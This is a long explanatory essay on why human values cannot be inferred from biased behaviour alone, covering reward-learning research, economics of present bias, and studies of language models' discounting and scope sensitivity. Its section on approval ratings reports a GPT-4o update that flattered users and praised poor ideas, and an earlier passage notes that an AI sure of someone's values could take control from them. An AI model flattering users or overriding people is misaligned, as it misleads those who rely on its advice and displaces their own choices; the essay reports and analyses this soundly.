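Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of these explanations by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Suppose the shortest program for Nadia's policy, covering everything she would ever do, is a billion bits long. Given any planner and reward function that fit her, a program needs only a few extra instructions to apply one to the other and produce her policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than a billion bits. A program also needs only a few extra instructions to produce each row of the table from her policy. For the middle row, it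 runs the policy and gives a reward of 1 if the action matches. All three explanations are therefore about as short as an explanation of Nadia can be.

Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested, would exclude all three rows. But one could still meet this requirement by using the top row for half of the situations Nadia might face and the middle row for the other half.

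### Is the sensible explanation longer?

The sensible explanation of Nadia might still be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann think this unlikely but don't prove it. They argue that a sensible explanation has to include how large each mistake is in each situation. In one well-known experiment, for example, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security number offered more for goods if the digits were high. A full account of this effect, called *anchoring*, would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person.

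They also argue that people's judgments about rationality vary too much for any simple rule to derive them from behaviour. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in different ways. People disagree about the Allais choices, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side.

These arguments show that the sensible explanation is long, but not that it is longer than the alternatives. Everything Nadia does is complicated, so every explanation of it is long. If her brain does contain something like a wish to save and a weakness for spending, describing them might be the shortest way to describe her behaviour. A similar proof would also seem to undermine physics. A law that "whatever happened, happens" could explain the history of the universe, but nobody considers it a serious alternative to gravity.

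Physicists, though, can choose between theories by how well they predict. Two explanations of Nadia's behaviour can always make the same predictions and still imply opposite conclusions about what would be good for her. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, which is a different purpose from predicting what they will do.

Armstrong and Mindermann have another argument that works even if the sensible explanation is very short. They reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible pair and have the planner seek low rewards wherever it used to seek high ones. Nadia now wants to be poor and pursues that goal badly, but she behaves exactly as before because the two reversals cancel out. The program is also about the same length, since an instruction to find the smallest number is about as long as one to find the largest.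 A preference for simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish Nadia's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann's results depend on the programming language. They hold for languages in which a few basic steps are short, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign. One could instead invent a language in which the sensible pair is written "0" and every other pair takes a million pages. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so a critic could insist on one that favours the sensible pair. But the critic would already have to know which pair was sensible to design that language.

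### What a wrong guess could cost

The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy under a given reward function. Suppose the app can decide for Nadia whether to save today's £100, and rewards range from −1 to 1. If saving is worth 1 and spending −1, an app that spends has a regret of 2, the largest possible. If the rewards are reversed, an app that saves has a regret of 2. An app that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in either case.

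Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in general that an AI with no information about the reward function can't guarantee anything better than this. Whatever policy π the AI follows,

largest regret of π over all reward functions ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy over all reward functions

Nadia's behaviour is consistent with every reward function, so watching her can't rule out the one on which the app does badly. That is the worst case, and an app that guessed she would like to be less short of money would probably do well, but it couldn't base that guess on her behaviour alone.

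The same ambiguity makes it hard to tell persuasion from manipulation. Suppose the app shows Nadia an advertisement for a phone and she buys it. The advertisement may have told her about something she wanted, or it may have bypassed her judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an AI *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour has high regret. We can't apply this definition until we know the reward function. They also point out that, under this definition, an AI that was sure of an irrational person's reward function would have a reason to take control away from that person.

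### When we already know the bias

The proof allows any planner, however bizarre. Psychologists know a good deal about how people decide, so perhaps an AI could start from that knowledge. Suppose it knows that Nadia discounts hyperbolically, and even knows her k. Skalse and Abate asked whether it could then work out her reward function.

They first had to say what a hyperbolic discounter does, since such a person's preferences change as time passes. They defined three types:

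- A *resolute* person makes the best plan by their preferences at the start and sticks to it.
- A *naïve* person makes the best plan at every step, wrongly assuming that they will follow it.
- A *sophisticated* person predicts what they will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction.

In the gym example, the resolute person joins and exercises, the naïve person joins and goes home, and the sophisticated person never joins. Skalse and Abate then added random slips to each type, so that better actions are more likely but not certain. All three types behave identically if they discount exponentially.

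Consider a naïve Nadia with k = 1 per month, so that next month's rewards count for half. Spending £100 today is worth 10 to her. Here are two possible reward functions for saving it:

- Reward A: saving is worth nothing today and 16 next month.
- Reward B: saving is worth 7 today, because it makes her feel responsible, and 2 next month.

Today, saving is worth 0 + 16/2 = 8 under A and 7 + 2/2 = 8 under B. Spending is worth 10 under both, so she usually spends. With a standard model of random slips, she would spend on about 88% of paydays under either reward function, so the app can't infer which one is hers even from how often she slips.

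But suppose the app is designed to help her by removing the discounting. Under A, saving is worth 16 and spending 10, so she should save. Under B, saving is worth 9, so she should spend. Even with an exact description of Nadia's bias, the app can't determine what she would do without it.

Skalse and Abate proved that examples like this are typical. In almost any setting with a limited number of steps, where some choice affects what happens next, every reward function has another that leads to the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only condition is that the person's discounting over the first step differs from the exponential discounter's. So the ambiguity is harmless if the app only has to predict what Nadia will do in this setting, but it causes trouble if the app has to correct her.

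Each of these results concerns behaviour in one setting, and evidence from another can help. A month ahead, saving £100 next payday is worth 0/2 + 16/3, or about 5.3, to Nadia under A, and 7/2 + 2/3, or about 4.2, under B. Spending it is worth 10/2 = 5 under either. She plans to save, which fits A but not B. But if we add to B 1 unit of pleasure from making a virtuous plan, planning to save is worth about 5.2, and B fits again. To choose A, we have to assume that she gets little or no pleasure from planning itself, much as we had to assume that the sleeper doesn't enjoy being woken.

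When several reward functions fit the data, most learning methods pick one more or less arbitrarily. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping all of them and choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. If A and B were the only candidates, spending could lose Nadia 6 and saving could lose her 1, so the app should encourage her to save. The remaining loss of 1 measures how far the data fall short of what the app needs. This is a sensible way to handle a short list of candidates, but something else has to produce the list. If the list includes every reward function, the choice of action is arbitrary again.

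### Procrastination and the unhealthy snack

Economists have run into the same difficulty. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show that finishing a job just before the deadline need not be a sign of present bias, though many economists have treated it as one.

Suppose a form has to be finished by tomorrow and takes one hour on a good day or five hours on a bad day, with equal chances of each. Someone with no present bias compares today's work with an expected three hours tomorrow, so they do the form today if it is a good day and wait if it is a bad one. Someone with β = 0.5, who gives tomorrow's work half weight, compares today's work with one and a half hours and makes the same choices. People may put a job off because they are present-biased or because they hope tomorrow will be easier.

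Heidhues and Strack assume that the cost of doing the task varies from day to day but always comes from the same distribution. They prove that anyone who hasn't yet done the task becomes more likely to do it, or at least no less likely, as the deadline approaches, whether or not they are present-biased. They also prove the converse. Take any pattern in which the daily chance of finishing is never zero or certain and never falls. For almost any amount of present bias, including none, some distribution of costs produces exactly that pattern. (The person must either foresee their present bias perfectly or not foresee it at all.)

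In one example, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has β = 1 and the other β = 0.8, and the hassle of paying varies in a slightly different way for each. Their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day.

Researchers usually get round this by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of costs. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person with no present bias and gave an imaginary researcher perfect data, including the true average and spread of the costs but not the shape of their distribution. With four standard shapes, the estimates of β ranged from 0.56 to 0.82, so the researcher would have diagnosed present bias in every case. The estimates were still well below 1 even when the researcher saw 30 or 60 days instead of five.

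Reversed plans are weaker evidence of error than they seem, because people with consistent preferences can produce the same pattern of choices. In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, about half of the choices made a week ahead were for a healthy snack, compared with only about 20% of those made on the day. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) reproduces these figures with imaginary people who are perfectly consistent.

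On the day, each of these people has a 20% chance of feeling stuffed, in which case the healthy snack is better for them by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1. Someone who doesn't know how they will feel should order the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. Suppose that a week ahead, 38% of people don't know how they will feel and 62% do. Then all of the 38% and a fifth of the 62% choose the healthy snack, about 50% in total. On the day, only the 20% who feel stuffed still want it. Everyone who switches goes from healthy to unhealthy, which looks just like temptation.

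This story is a little contrived, and I doubt many office workers order fruit as insurance against feeling stuffed.

But rejecting it for that reason relies on a belief about people's tastes that doesn't come from their choices. Strack and Taubinsky consider choices along a single scale, such as how much work to do today, when people have a favourite point and like options less the further they are from it. They prove that reversals then rule out consistency only if, for some pair of options, the preference on the day is always the opposite of the preference in advance. They know of no experiment that has found this.

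The result also weakens the evidence from Augenblick's experiment with the Greek letters. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that the experiment's data fit any average β from 0.66 to 1.12, even after excluding the most extreme fifth of individual estimates. Stable differences between people explain at most 2% of the variation in how subjects revised their choices, so much of the rest probably comes from something that changes from week to week, such as how busy people are.

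They suggest asking people, both a week ahead and on the day, how much money they would give up to get the snack they prefer. Suppose someone would pay $1 for the healthy snack a week ahead. On the day, there is a 20% chance they would pay $5 for it and an 80% chance they would pay $1 for the unhealthy one. On average, the healthy snack is then worth only 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 more to them on the day. A consistent person's average would still be $1. This method works if a dollar is worth the same to people whether or not they are hungry, which seems a safe assumption for small sums paid much later.

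Researchers also see only the choices people make, not what they would have done if they had chosen differently earlier. According to *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023), it is very challenging to work out what time inconsistency implies for such data. The paper gives a full answer only for a more abstract model, with several observations of the same person.

### What can supply the missing premise?

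People often agree about each other's mistakes. Nadia's friends would all say she wants to save. The proof applies to them as much as to an AI, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some premises they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. An AI would need some too, and it might look for them in several places.

The most obvious evidence is what Nadia says. If she tells the app every month that she wishes she had saved, it seems perverse to ignore her. But talking is also behaviour, and the greedy planner can explain it just as easily, with a reward of 1 for saying "I wish I had saved". To learn from her words, the app has to assume that people who express regret are usually reporting what they value, which is reasonable within limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values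 change with the order of the questions, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. People can also change their minds several times about whether a habit is a weakness or one of life's pleasures, without changing the habit.

Commitments seem to be clearer evidence of time inconsistency. Suppose Nadia pays £5 for an account that blocks withdrawals. Heidhues and Strack note that in the β-δ model, anyone who pays to have fewer options must be time-inconsistent. The app still has to assume that she chose carefully and had no other reason to want the account, such as hiding money from her brother. If she turns the account down, the app learns little, because she may want the money available for emergencies. In Heidhues and Strack's model, even people who know they are present-biased never want an earlier deadline, because the task might be easy on any extra day. If she buys the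 account, this shows that she expects to disagree with herself later, but the app needs a further premise to conclude that it should follow the preference she had when she bought it.

An AI could look at how people reach their decisions instead of relying on more behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice stays in. She may want to win money and be going by the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her choice is the same either way, but if we could see that she based it on the odds and not on Bob's manner, we would know that she wanted the money.

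*Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, a post by Armstrong, applies this idea to anchoring. Someone sees a random number and then says how much they would pay for a book. The random number gets a quarter of the weight in their answer. If they would otherwise pay £20 and the number is 80, they offer 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = £35.

Armstrong supposes that the valuation comes from three parts of the mind. One tracks how much the person needs the book, one compares it with similar objects, and one registers how they feel on seeing it. If the number affects the part that tracks need, anchoring is an error, because a random number has no bearing on whether anyone needs a book. Anchoring is also an error if the number affects the comparison. But if the number affects the feelings, it is slightly more plausible that the person enjoys naming a price close to the number they saw. A scream would also affect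 their feelings, and that effect would not be a miscalculation.

We could ask the same about Nadia. Her spending is probably an error if delay makes her underestimate next month's savings, but it could be a value if she estimates them correctly and the delay affects only how much she cares about them.

Armstrong accepts that this method still needs normative assumptions. Someone has to decide which part of a brain tracks need, and that a number entering that part is noise. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off the model. The rule about feelings is also doubtful. Joe feels attracted to whichever cake is at the front of the counter, but that alone doesn't mean he values the cake's position.

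One reader of the post argued that if two wirings differ, we could tell them apart from behaviour alone by giving the person enough different inputs. Armstrong replied that this works for his simple example but would be much harder for a messy brain. Brain scans might therefore be useful in practice, even if a perfect observer of behaviour would not need them.

In Armstrong's next version of the example, the person has a model of themselves. When asked today what they will offer for the book tomorrow, they predict £20, without accounting for the effect of the number. The prediction is wrong, but it may describe well what they think the book is worth. In a further version, the person sometimes knows about the effect, and whenever they do, they arrange not to see the number. It is then very natural to say they regard anchoring as a bias. The normative assumption is that a person's values are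 the ones they believe they have.

Avoiding the number is much better evidence than leaving it out of a prediction. People leave many things out of their picture of themselves without rejecting them, including kindness they show without noticing. If leaving something out were enough, Nadia's spending would count as an error while she naïvely expected to save next month, but as one of her values once experience had taught her to expect to spend, even though she had only become better at predicting herself.

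## What have AI systems learned from choices that contain these patterns?

We can't tell people's values from their errors by behaviour alone, so anyone who builds an AI to learn values from choices has to give it some assumption about how people go wrong. Some researchers have built a particular bias into the AI's model of the person, and others have tried to have the AI infer the bias. Developers of language models mostly do neither.

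### Two walks past a donut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built hyperbolic discounting into a program that infers people's tastes from where they walk. In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a donut shop and she eats there instead. Another branch was closer to where she started, so if she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone there. Beth starts from the same place but takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

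Suppose that a donut is worth 10 when eaten and −8 one step later, and that a meal at the café is worth 8. Both women discount hyperbolically with k = 1. At the start, the nearer branch is three steps away, the shop on the route is four and the café is five:

nearer branch: 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.90

shop on the route: 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67

café: 8/6 = 1.33

So Alice sets off for the café. At the shop door, the donut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café is worth 8/2 = 4, so she goes in. She is a naive discounter, who didn't expect to change her mind. Beth is a sophisticated discounter. Her detour puts the café seven steps away, so it is worth 8/8 = 1, but that is still better than ending up with a donut.

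The program calculates how likely the observed walk would be under many combinations of tastes, discount rates and amounts of random error. For Alice, it infers that either she moves almost at random or she is naive and prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the donut.

In another test, someone ate donuts on two walks and went to the café on a third, taking Beth's detour. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the third walk as a random slip. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the program, but with a margin of error of seven points, the result is also consistent with an even split.

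Other experiments by Evans and colleagues suggest that people blame temptation mainly when they already know what someone wants. Judges who had seen two earlier trips straight to the café rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk. Judges who hadn't seen those trips more often suggested that she didn't know about the nearer branch, or liked its donuts less. A program that agrees with human judges has only matched their assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgment is a priority.

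### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Building the wrong bias into an AI's model of a person can be harmful. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows a month for a two-week paper and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated how long the work would take. An AI that attributed the late nights to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

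Shah and colleagues therefore had a neural network learn how people plan. They simulated twelve kinds of walker on small grid maps, where seven squares held rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly, and five had biases, including both types of hyperbolic discounter. The other six were the same walkers with random slips. For each kind, they gave the network the walker's behavior on 8,000 maps.

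This required two assumptions. The first was that a walker plans in the same way on every map. For the second, Shah and colleagues tried two alternatives: telling the network the rewards on 7,000 of the maps, or assuming that the walker was close to a perfect planner and training the network to plan perfectly before it saw any data. They scored each learner by how much of the available reward an agent would collect if it pursued the rewards the learner had inferred:

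| Learner | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes perfect planning with random slips | 79.7% |
| Learns the bias, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learns the bias, knowing the rewards on most maps | 89.5% |
| Learns the bias without the second assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the bias gained 7 to 10 points over assuming random slips. But a neural network only approximates planning, and the approximation lost more points than learning the bias gained. When the walker was a perfect planner, a learner with an exact planning method scored 98.1%, while the network that was given most of the rewards scored 86.9%. The exact method also did better on naive discounters who never slipped (96.1% against 91.1%), although it ignored their bias. When the discounters also made random slips, the exact method's score fell to 47.7%, while the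 network scored 98.5%.

The learner in the last row learned almost nothing about what the walkers wanted, but it was the best at predicting what they would do. On new maps, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started from perfect planning. A developer who wanted to learn what people value, but chose between these two learners by how accurately they predict behavior, would pick the wrong one.

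### Mistakes that reveal more than good planning

A person's bias can also help an observer who knows about it infer what the person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers with four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward function she had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Identifying one of four reward functions takes as much information as two yes-or-no answers. The short-sighted driver's behaviour supplied about half of that, and the far-sighted driver's almost none.

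Chan and colleagues also simulated several other irrationalities in small random problems. With hyperbolic discounting and all but one of the others, an observer who knew about the bias learned more than from a perfect planner, at least at some strength of the bias. The exception replaces a reward of r with log(1 + r), which Chan and colleagues use to represent loss aversion and scope insensitivity. It probably does worse because it makes different rewards harder to tell apart, turning 100 and 1,000 into 4.6 and 6.9. So even an AI that knew exactly how a donor compresses numbers might learn less about how much the donor values each life than it would if the donor multiplied that value by the number of lives.

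These results all come from simulations. To score a learner on real people, experimenters would have to know what those people really wanted, and they could only find out from behaviour or reports that might contain the same biases.

### The cost of the wrong assumption

Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematic bias as random mistakes could be worse than not watching the person at all. Suppose a short-sighted walker takes a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a large one further off. An observer that assumes the walker saw both will conclude that the two rewards are worth nearly the same to the walker, and would have done better to keep its initial guess. But observers that assumed the right kind of bias and got its strength wrong often did much better than those that assumed random mistakes.

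A roughly correct model of the person may not be enough. Skalse and Abate argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that no realistic model will ever be completely right, and they prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even a tiny error in the model can lead to a badly wrong reward function.

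Suppose Nadia, the reluctant saver, discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.90 a month. She can have 8 today, or take another option that pays something today and something next month. Here are two reward functions for the other option:

- Reward C: 0 today and 10 next month, worth 0.90 × 10 = 9.
- Reward D: −900 today and 1,010 next month, worth −900 + 0.90 × 1,010 = 9.

Nadia makes the same choices under both reward functions. But suppose the app uses a discount factor of 0.89 for her. It then calculates that the other option is worth 8.9 under C and −1.1 under D, so she should take it under C and refuse it under D. Her behaviour doesn't show which reward function is hers, so whichever one the app picks could be badly wrong. Any error in the discount factor, however small, causes the same problem if the rewards can be large enough.

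That last condition matters because nobody deciding between 8 and 9 is likely to have −900 and 1,010 in mind. If all rewards were between −100 and 100, an error of 0.01 would change the value of the other option by only about 1. Chan and colleagues' observers in the random problems had just 64 reward functions to consider, which may be why a roughly correct model was good enough for them. Skalse and Abate agree that ruling out extreme reward functions might help, but anyone who does this has to avoid ruling out the true one.

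If people's mistakes really are random slips of the standard kind, a learner that misjudges how often they slip will still rank every plan correctly. So developers needn't worry much about fixing β, the parameter for how often raters slip, at the wrong value.

### Delayed money

Language models learn first from text, including text by people who are impatient or don't weigh harms by their number and probability, and then from ratings. People's errors aren't labeled as errors in either stage, so we might expect the models to show the same patterns in their own choices.

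*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested models for hyperbolic discounting by offering them a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the paper estimated the amount that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. In larger models, the hyperbolic fit was generally better and the exponential fit worse.

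But models can discount hyperbolically and still be far more patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between money now and money later. Claude and Gemini both had a discount rate of 0.0016 per day, compared with 0.013 for people. At these rates, $100 in thirty days is worth about $95 today to Claude and Gemini and $72 to a typical person.

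Some models have no clear pattern. A sensible chooser is more likely to wait when the later payment is larger or the delay is shorter. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested didn't do this consistently, including several that reason before answering. Mazeika and colleagues left models without consistent discount curves out of their main analysis, so their results describe only the more consistent models.

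Even an orderly hyperbolic curve doesn't show that a model is time inconsistent. As with Ainslie's subjects, we would need to ask again later. It is also unclear how to interpret a chatbot's answer, since a chatbot doesn't spend money. The answer may be a guess at what a person would choose, or at what a prudent person should choose.

### Lives and rivers

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of people. They found that a logarithmic curve often fitted the results well:

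U(N) = a ln(N) + b

On this curve, going from one life to two adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This isn't necessarily evidence of severe scope insensitivity, because Mazeika and colleagues inferred the curve partly from how consistently a model preferred one outcome to another. A model that cared about every life equally would still produce a logarithmic curve if it preferred 2,000 lives to 1,000 only as consistently as two to one. Similarly, a person can be equally sure that two is more than one and that 2,000 is more than 1,000.

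Gambles are a better test of whether the logarithm measures how much a model values lives. If it does, the model should be indifferent between saving about 32 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either 1,000 people or one, because the average of ln(1,000) and ln(1) is about ln(31.6). The coin toss would save about 500 people on average, so a model that preferred to save 40 for certain would give up about 460 lives on average.

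Newer models' utilities also rise little as the number of lives saved grows. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated that Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, gave a utility of 2.91 to saving 60 humans and 2.27 to saving two. The paper also describes a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour, so these numbers may not predict how a model would spend a charity's budget.

Ratings are flatter still in some models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums from 20p to £12. When a model saw one sum at a time, its rating grew as a power of the amount, with exponents from 0.01 to 0.37 across nine models. With an exponent of 0.37, winning £12 is rated about four and a half times as good as winning 20p. With an exponent of 0.03, it is rated only 13% better. But a rating of a feeling isn't a price,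 so this result resembles the film-star reading of the bird survey.

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, did ask about prices. They gave six models a survey that economists had previously used with American households, about a yearly tax to improve rivers and lakes. The models had to advise a family of four on how to vote. These are the estimates for one type of improvement and an income of $75,000:

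| | Local watershed | Another watershed of the same size | Whole region, about 25 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 |
| People | $316 | $165 | $300 |

A family can reasonably care most about the rivers near home. But in every row, the figures for the two single watersheds add up to more than the figure for the whole region, which contains both of them and many others, though for Sonnet 5 the difference is within the margin of error. Diminishing returns may explain part of this, but they would have to set in very quickly.

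Alexander and Kling report that the two newest models passed all three tests of scope they could score. The tests required that a bigger improvement not be worth less than a smaller one it includes, that a watershed elsewhere be worth less than the family's own, and that the whole region not be worth less than the local watershed inside it. None of these tests measures how much more the larger amount is worth. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, priced the whole region below the local watershed in five of eight comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse, recommending a yes vote every time in the first round, even on a tax of $3,000 a year.

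Alexander and Kling argue that a failure of this kind is a mistake in an adviser, whether or not it is one in a respondent. A person who would pay less for the whole region may have limited attention, but an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has let the client down. That seems right, and it avoids the question of whether the model itself values rivers. How much more the adviser should recommend paying for the region still depends on what the family cares about.

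### Small risks

Researchers often describe how models respond to risk using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In one common version, people treat a probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

A γ of 1 leaves probabilities unchanged. With γ = 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for people choosing between possible gains, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5%. With γ = 1.5, it counts as about 0.1%, which is close to ignoring it.

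Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that prospect theory often predicted models' choices, including reasoning models'. But the scenario explained much of the variation in how much risk the models accepted. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) also found that models' decisions were unstable when the models were uncertain about the odds. If γ, the theory's probability-weighting parameter, changes with the scenario, no single value describes how a model treats small risks.

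*Utility Engineering* gives some reason to expect that larger models neglect small risks less. Larger models gave a lottery a value closer to the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability. But Mazeika and colleagues' example of a lottery is a 50% chance of $100, and a model could value that lottery correctly and still ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood.

### From the text or from the tuning?

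Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resembled each other more, and suggested that this was because developers train them on much of the same text. Payne likewise thinks that models pick up human biases from language. Training text is a plausible cause, but developers also tune their models in similar ways, often with ratings from similar people. A better test would compare a model's answers to the same questions before and after tuning.

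When two Qwen models were asked to answer the discounting questionnaire as someone addicted to heroin, they discounted about 1.6 times as steeply as usual. Actual heroin patients discounted about twice as steeply as other people. So the models had learned something about how impatience varies between people, presumably from text, even though their usual answers were much more patient than most people's. Tuning may have made them more patient, since raters probably like prudent financial advice, but the questionnaire doesn't show this.

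Doing the sums removes some of these patterns in people, but the evidence that reasoning removes them in AI systems is mixed. *Utility Engineering* also reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and Mazeika later said that such exchange rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned first. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that reasoning and conversational models make risky choices differently. Payne's results and the disorderly discounting in *Sparks of Rationality* are evidence that reasoning doesn't remove the patterns. In an earlier round of Alexander and Kling's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o named prices 2.8 and 2.3 times as high when they were allowed to reason first, but this doesn't show that reasoning made the prices more sensitive to the size of the region.

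### Approval in the moment

The timing of ratings can also introduce a bias. A user rates an answer seconds after reading it, but the advice may affect them for years.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged people's doubts or anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May 2025, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In tests before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

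Suppose an honest answer scores 2 on the main signal and 0 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 1 and 1.5. If thumbs ratings have a weight of w, the flattering answer wins when 1 + 1.5w is more than 2, so it wins whenever w is above two thirds. This can happen without any rater making a serious mistake. Raters may accurately report how the answer felt, and some people do want encouragement more than criticism. But someone who put their savings into a bad business because ChatGPT called it brilliant might not discover their mistake until a year later, when they can no longer rate the answer. OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

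*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies a similar problem on media platforms. In the model, users have both considered preferences and impulses, but the platform observes only their behavior. The paper shows that even a platform designed to please its users can make them worse off, because it treats impulsive use as evidence of enjoyment.

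Here is a simple case. Someone opens a video feed to watch ten good clips, each worth 1 to them after allowing for the time it takes. Every clip after that costs them 1, because they would rather be asleep. But each time they mean to stop, there is a probability p that they watch another clip anyway, so on average they watch p/(1 − p) extra clips. The platform can leave the feed as it is, find better clips, or make the feed harder to put down:

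| Feed | Good clips | p | Average clips watched | Average value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| Better clips | 15 | 0.5 | 16 | 14 |
| Harder to put down | 10 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |

Both changes increase viewing, so more viewing is sometimes a good sign. But a platform that measures what people want by how much they watch will choose the third feed, which is worth the least to them. Checking whether viewers come back might not reveal the mistake, because an evening with the third feed is still worth slightly more than nothing. If the platform raised p to 0.95, the average evening would be worth −9, and viewers who realised this would delete the app.

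## Would people keep these patterns on reflection?

People who can't stop watching a video feed might say the next morning that they would rather have slept. Many philosophers would give that answer more weight than the viewing, because the person gave it under better conditions. *Idealisation* goes further and defines a person's values as what they would want under improved conditions. Yudkowsky's proposal about Fred and the two boxes applies this idea to AI.

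### Advice from a better-informed self

The philosopher Peter Railton argues that something is good for you if a fully informed version of you would want you to want it, given your actual circumstances. You follow that person's advice, which may differ from what they would do themselves. Someone with perfect self-control, for example, wouldn't need an alarm clock across the room, but might well advise their actual self to put one there.

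David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would desire to desire it after imagining it as fully as possible. Michael Smith asked what you would want if you were fully rational, and expected all fully rational people to agree. If Smith is right, there is one answer to how much someone in Maria's position should pay to save 10,000 strangers, while on Railton's account the answer can differ between people in that position.

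These philosophers wanted to explain what makes something good, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that an AI could carry out. A comment on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes it. Suppose someone is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. The AI builds a model of the person's choices, which predicts that they will drink it. The AI then separates the desires in the model from the beliefs, replaces those beliefs with its own, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that the person would choose water.

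The difficult step is separating what people want from their mistaken beliefs and other errors, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that people's choices alone don't determine where one ends and the other begins.

### What would better conditions change?

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together.

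Knowing more helps most with small risks. Someone who had never experienced a rare loss would presumably reconsider on learning the odds. But McClelland's subjects already knew the odds and still split between opposite extremes.

Giving people every fact wouldn't help either. A homeowner who knew everything would know whether the river was going to flood this year, and would buy insurance only if it was. They wouldn't face a 1 in 1,000 risk, so it is unclear how their choices could show what to do about one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, instead describes hypothetical people who know everything the AI knows. They would still be unsure about the river if the AI was.

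More knowledge removes present bias only when the cause is poor foresight. The sleeper already has the facts, and the people in the bird survey knew the number of birds. Under Lewis's condition, they would also have to imagine the birds as fully as possible. Nobody can picture 200,000 birds, so the AI would have to guess how people would feel if they had a very different imagination. They might offer much more than $88, or they might feel very little.

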